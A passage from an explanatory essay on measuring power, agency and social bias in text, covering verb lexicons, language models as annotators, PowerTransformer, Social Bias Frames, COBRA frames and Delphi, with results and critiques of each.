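So the result of the battle does not fully explain the gaps. Slant may explain the rest, but so may differences that the labels "win", "loss" and "draw" don't record, such as whether a victory was narrow or a rout, or whether a side was attacking or under siege. The editions also describe different wars. Vietnam, for instance, fought France and the United States, and any account would use forceful verbs for those countries because of their air power.

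The verb "award" gives more direct evidence that editors describe wars differently across languages. It makes up 3% of the verbs in favourable Russian descriptions of Russia's own side, but only 0.02% in Japanese and 0.01% in Hebrew. Russian articles often mention medals, as in one about a platoon leader who died in a bayonet charge and received the Cross of St. George posthumously. Editors choose whether to mention a medal, regardless of who won the battle.

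A stronger test would compare the two sides' articles about the same battle. If both editions describe it the same way, a gap of 0.3 in one should appear as −0.3 in the other. If each favours its own side, the two gaps will add up to more than zero. Editions with no side in the war could serve as another baseline, since Xia and Gomez-Zara found that these portray battles much like one another.

### Language models as annotators

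Unlike a verb lexicon, a language model can use a whole passage, but its scores may also reflect assumptions about who is powerful. Field and Tsvetkov (2019) encountered this problem in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis* when they scored people directly from the numbers that ELMo and BERT, another early language model, assigned to their names in context. The versions they tried got 37 to 55% of the same 49 pairs from the #MeToo articles right, compared with 71% for the verb-based method.

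They suspect the models had learned from other texts that men such as the film producer Harvey Weinstein were powerful, whereas these articles described the men's downfall. BERT did better when they hid the name and left only the surrounding words, which supports this explanation.

The order of the methods reversed on the task of reproducing Forbes magazine's ranking of the 20 most powerful people of 2016. The best version that used names alone correlated with the ranking at 0.51, and the verb method at −0.12. General information about who is powerful helps with that task but makes it harder to measure how a particular text portrays someone.

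Khanehzar, Cohn and colleagues tested models of this generation on the verbs themselves in *Probing Power by Prompting* (2023). The models filled in "more" or "less" after sentences like "The crowd hails the leader" to indicate whether the leader has more or less power than the crowd. The test sentences used common first names instead, so that words like "leader" would not give the answer away.

The best model reached an F1 of 60% without special training, compared with 40% for always giving the more common answer. After training on labelled verbs, the best model reached 79%. But the correct answers came from the 2017 lexicon, so these scores measure how well a model reproduces the lexicon and cannot show that a model is more accurate than it. Khanehzar and colleagues also left out verbs that imply equal power, so the models did not have to make the distinction that the original annotators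 found hardest.

Today's models are far more capable. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) compared how three of them, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and human annotators rated 200 short passages for nine qualities, five about agency and four about setting. Agreement between models and people averaged an alpha of 0.71, about the same as agreement among people (0.75 for agency and 0.69 for setting).

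However, Johnson and colleagues use "agency" to mean how central a character's viewpoint, feelings, thoughts, conflicts and changes are to a passage. A woman who waits anxiously for news could rate highly on several of these, but "wait" gives her low agency in the 2017 lexicon. They also did not test a verb lexicon. Their results suggest that current models can apply a detailed definition about as consistently as people do, so models could plausibly annotate power and agency in the older sense. To find out whether models are more accurate than the lexicon, researchers would need to use both to score the same people in the same texts, and compare the results with judgments by readers who had seen neither set of scores.

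Neugarten thinks a large language model might well detect power and agency more accurately than the lexicon, but values the lexicon because its scores are easy to inspect. Riveter can list every verb that contributed to a score, which is how the mistake about the shaken head was found. A language model can also give reasons for a score, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

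## From verbs to whole statements: Choi's later work on social bias

The sentence "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified, though neither "lower" nor "hire" carries that meaning. The implication comes from the whole sentence, which makes sense only if hiring more women would mean accepting weaker candidates. A verb lexicon cannot record this implication, even if all its labels are accurate.

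For *Event2Mind* (2018), Rashkin, Sap, Choi and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words the likely intentions behind about 25,000 everyday events, such as drinking coffee in the morning, and the likely reactions to them. Sap's dissertation, *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models* (2021), which Choi co-supervised, describes the project's successor, ATOMIC (2019), as 877,000 if-then statements, for example that if someone calls the police, they want to report a crime.

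### Rewriting a character's agency

*PowerTransformer* (2020), by Xinyao Ma, Sap, Rashkin and Choi, applies the verb labels to a new task, editing text. Its system rewrites a sentence to raise or lower a character's agency. For instance, it should turn "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" into something like "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". Of Choi's later projects described here, this one has the most direct link to connotation frames, because it uses the 2017 agency lexicon to train the system, steer its word choice and score the results.

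Ma and colleagues had no collection of sentences paired with higher- or lower-agency versions, so they trained the system on two substitute tasks. In both, a program looks up a sentence's verbs in the lexicon, labels the sentence with the agency level most of them have, and blanks out the verbs that indicate that level. The system receives the blanked sentence and a marker for high, neutral or low agency.

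In the reconstruction task, the system has to restore the original sentence, so it learns which verbs go with which marker. The training data were 10,721 sentences from short stories. In the paraphrase task, it has to produce a different wording of the sentence, which teaches it to change more than the verb. For this, Ma and colleagues used 45,000 pairs of similar lines from film and television subtitles, with the marker set to the agency of the second line. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

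L = L(reconstruction) + L(paraphrase)

Each error is the average of −log p over the words of the correct output, where p is the probability the system assigned to each word. A user rewrites a new sentence by setting the marker to the desired level.

A further step favours suitable verbs while the system is writing. Like other language models, it gives every word a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Ma and colleagues add a bonus before the conversion:

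P(word) ∝ exp(score + β · match)

Here "match" is the word's entry for the desired level in a table built from the lexicon, and β is 5. If the entry is 1, the bonus multiplies the word's odds relative to an unlabelled word by e^5, or about 148.

These are the results on sentences that the system had not seen in training:

| Version | Reached the target agency (%) | Similarity to the original (maximum 1) |
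|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase task only | 30 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase task, with bonus | 42 | 0.90 |
| Both tasks | 77 | 0.96 |
| Both tasks, with bonus | 89 | 0.96 |

The first column makes the system look better than it is, because the same lexicon determines which verbs get the bonus and whether the rewrite counts as a success. The similarity score is not very informative either. On a separate test, a rival method scored 0.95 even though it sometimes changed nothing or made irrelevant changes, and reached the target agency only 13% of the time.

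Human judgements are better evidence. Raters compared rewrites of 100 test sentences and thought the full system reached the desired agency more often than two rival methods and the version without the bonus. But they thought the full system preserved the original meaning less well than the version without the bonus.

Ma and colleagues accept part of this cost on purpose. "Ana wandered" and "Ana strutted" could describe the same walk, so rewording is enough there. But no rewording makes daydreaming decisive, so the system must be free to change what happens. Some of its changes are hard to defend:

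| Original | Rewrite | Intended agency |
|---|---|---|
| Allie was failing science class. | Allie was taking science class. | Higher |
| Clint paused on the trail. | Clint walked on the trail heading down. | Higher |
| After the party I headed home. | After the party I stayed home. | Lower |

Allie's failure may be the point of her story. Taking a class also isn't a notable act of will, although "take" evidently counts as a high-agency verb. A novelist can reject the suggested edit, but in a news report, which Ma and colleagues also mention as a possible use, it would make the sentence false.

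Their film study had a related problem. They took 767 scripts from the collection used in the 2017 study and rewrote the narration about women, but left the narration about men unchanged. They then ran a regression like the one from 2017, but with positive coefficients indicating an association with men. The coefficient for high-agency verbs was 1.2 in the original scripts and −62.6 after the rewriting. Ma and colleagues aimed to bring women's agency closer to men's, but they produced a large bias in the opposite direction, which they present as a success.

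Taken literally, a coefficient of −62.6 would mean that an increase of one standard deviation in high-agency verbs divides the odds that a character is male by about 10^27. Coefficients this extreme usually arise when a regression can separate two groups almost perfectly. The rewritten women had probably become easy to identify because they were given high-agency verbs throughout. A fairer procedure would stop rewriting once women and men had similar scores, and would not change scenes in which a woman has good reason to wait or hesitate.

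### Seven questions about a statement

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) describes whole statements instead of labelling verbs. Choi and her co-authors write that people project bias mostly "in all the implied layers of meanings", and seldom in what they state outright. The table shows the seven variables of a Social Bias Frame for a post whose writer jokes about being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names.

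| Variable | Possible answers | Answer for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Yes, maybe, no | Yes |
| Intent to offend | Yes, probably, probably not, no | No |
| Lewdness | Yes, maybe, no | No |
| Group implications | Yes, or no if it targets only an individual | Yes |
| Targeted group | Free text | Korean people |
| Implied statement | Free text | They have weird names |
| In-group language (the writer may belong to the group) | Yes, maybe, no | No |

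Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first judged whether a post was offensive, whether the writer meant to offend, and whether it was lewd. Only those who thought it might be offensive then answered whether it targeted a group. If they said it did, they named the group, wrote two to four stereotypes that the post implied, and judged whether the writer might belong to the group.

This order saves work, but a worker who sees no offence in a post cannot record a stereotype, so stereotypes in subtle posts are the most likely to be missed. To reduce the problem, the researchers asked whether a post could be offensive to anyone and had three workers judge each post.

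The corpus contains 44,671 posts and about 34,000 distinct pairs of a group and an implied statement about it. Offensive posts are rare online, so Sap and colleagues looked in places where they are common. Nearly a third of the posts come from three Reddit forums for deliberately offensive jokes, and over a quarter come from extremist or misogynist communities. Only 2,011 come from a collection of microaggressions, slights that the speaker may not intend. The remark about hiring standards, the corpus's best-known example, is a slight of this kind, and much of the corpus is far more openly hostile.

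Annotator agreement (alpha) averaged 0.45, higher than the 0.25 to 0.34 for the verb labels but below the usual threshold of 0.67. It was 0.51 for offensiveness and 0.62 for lewdness, but only 0.17 for in-group language. The average appears to leave out the implied statements, which are the most original part of the frame and the hardest to compare. All the annotators lived in the United States or Canada, and 82% of them were White.

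*Social Bias Frames* is less closely connected to the earlier frames than the shared name suggests. Sap and Choi worked on both, and the paper cites the 2017 film study as related work and Event2Mind and ATOMIC as inspiration for its free-text answers. But it uses none of the verb labels, and it covers what a statement implies about a whole group, while the 2017 study scored individual characters.

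### Training GPT-2 to fill in the frame

Sap and colleagues then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to produce these frames. A language model predicts the next word of a text, so they wrote each post and its frame as one long sequence:

post → lewd? → offensive? → intended? → group targeted? → group → implied statement → in-group?

Each yes-or-no answer is a special word added to the model's vocabulary, and the group and the implied statement are ordinary text. Training minimises the average error over the whole sequence:

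L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the length of the sequence and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct word wᵢ given everything before it. Given only a new post, the model generates the rest of the sequence one word at a time. Each answer influences the later ones, so after predicting "not offensive", the model is unlikely to predict a targeted group.

The model can still contradict itself, such as by marking a post as inoffensive but also as offending a group. Sap and colleagues tried recomputing the yes-or-no answers to fit the generated text, but this made little difference, much like the consistency rules of 2016.

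| Variable | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewdness | 84.5 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| Offensiveness | 89.8 | 70.2 | 78.8 |
| Intent to offend | 90.8 | 69.2 | 78.6 |
| Group implications | 70.5 | 69.4 | 69.9 |

When GPT-2 marked a post as offensive, it was usually right, but it missed about three in ten offensive posts. It never predicted in-group language on the test posts.

GPT-2 was worse at writing the implied statement than at naming the group. It scored 52 and 77 respectively on BLEU, which measures, out of 100, how far an answer shares words and word pairs with the annotators' answers. BLEU is crude, since a good explanation loses points for using different words and a bad one gains them for repeating common phrases, so Sap and colleagues also read a selection of the outputs. GPT-2 did well when the stereotype used the same words as the post, but otherwise tended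 to produce a generic insult about the group.

In one post, the writer admits to being bothered by all-female casts but never having noticed the hundreds of films without any women. The annotators thought the post implied that women are not good actors or cannot play leading roles. GPT-2's output included no group or stereotype. Sap and colleagues count this as a failure to detect subtle bias, but the writer may well be making fun of people who object to all-female casts. The right answer depends on the writer's attitude, which is unclear from the post alone.

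These results come from GPT-2, a 2019 model. By 2023, annotators accepted nearly all of the explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote for a similar task. Current models are much stronger still, so GPT-2's scores don't show what they can do. A useful new test would need posts that were not online when the models were trained, and people to judge the explanations, because a model may have seen the published corpus and its answers.

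### Who is speaking, and who is judging

The main objection to this kind of labelling is that offence depends on who says something, in what dialect, and who judges it, and a better model does not remove that objection. Sap, Choi and other colleagues had found evidence of this in 2019. As Sap recounts, programs that detect toxic language flagged sentences in African American English, and sentences by African American authors, more often than those by White authors. In an experiment, annotators were significantly less likely to call a sentence in African American English offensive if the researchers had pointed out its dialect.

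Some of the apparent toxicity therefore came from annotators not knowing the dialect or not considering it, and programs trained on their labels can learn the same mistake. Social Bias Frames are open to this problem too, since 4% of the annotators were Black and fewer than 10% of the posts showed signs of African American English. Sap and colleagues warn others to check for such bias before using the data. The in-group question was meant to account for the speaker's identity, since a slur can be friendly between members of the group it refers to, but annotators hardly agreed on the answers and GPT-2 did not learn to predict them.

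Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, responded by adding context to the frame. Sap is a co-author, but Choi is not. The paper's example is "your English is very good", which is a compliment from a language teacher to a student but can be an insult from a White man to a non-White colleague. A COBRA frame describes the situation, speaker and listener, then explains the statement in that setting, including the likely emotional reaction and longer-term effects, such as avoiding a particular teacher.

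COBRA frames also have an entry for power, which means a social inequality between the speaker and the listener or target, such as a racial one. This entry has little in common with the 2017 power label, which describes the authority that a verb implies.

Most of the new data is machine-written. Zhou and colleagues took 11,648 statements from an existing machine-written set and used GPT-3.5 to generate the contexts and explanations, producing about 32,600 frames. In a sample of 567 explanations, at least two of three annotators rated 97% as likely, and all three did so for 84%. These ratings are strong evidence that the explanations are plausible, but weaker evidence that they match the reactions of real listeners, who took no part.

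To test whether context helps, they trained a smaller model on these frames. All three annotators accepted 75% of its explanations when it had the context, compared with 67% for a version that was never given any. A harder test used 172 statements, each in one offensive and one harmless setting. The table gives the published accuracy and the share of harmless cases each model classified correctly, which is calculated from the published figures.

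| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmless cases recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55 | 11 |
| Trained model with context | 67 | 34 |
| Larger trained model with context | 71 | 46 |

The version without context necessarily scored 50%, because it received the same words in both settings, gave the same answer twice and was right once. The models with context still labelled most of the harmless cases offensive. GPT-3.5 classified a professor's remark that a student was articulate as offensive, on the grounds that it implied people of colour usually are not, although the example did not mention race. A moderation tool with this tendency would flag harmless speech, repeating the kind of error found in 2019.

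COBRA frames answer only part of the objection. They account for the speaker and the situation but not for disagreement between judges, because the harder test kept only the 172 of 982 statements on which all three annotators agreed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people differ over what is offensive, and leave those differences to later work. A moderator often doesn't know who wrote a post, so the context the frame requires may be missing.

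### From bias labels to moral judgements

Choi and colleagues later used the Social Bias Frames data in Delphi, a model they trained to predict people's moral judgements of everyday situations. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues explain that they turned each post into the act of saying or posting it. They labelled the act "bad" if the annotators had found the post offensive or lewd, and "good" otherwise. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an outside study of Delphi, describes the same conversion.

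This link is well documented, but the converted posts supplied only 28,242 of Delphi's 1.67 million examples, or 1.7%. The conversion also removed the named groups and implied stereotypes, so Delphi was trained on the judgement that a remark is bad but not on what the remark implies. The conversion kept the judgements of the same mostly White annotators.

Jiang and colleagues included the posts to counteract racism and sexism in the model. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the remark about lowering standards to hire women as an example of what Delphi should learn to label "problematic". They also report that some bias remained. When they tested Delphi on some 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, its output denied the right in 1.3% of cases, and in 6% of cases about groups defined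 by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. The test does not separate the effect of the Social Bias Frames examples from that of the rest of the training data.
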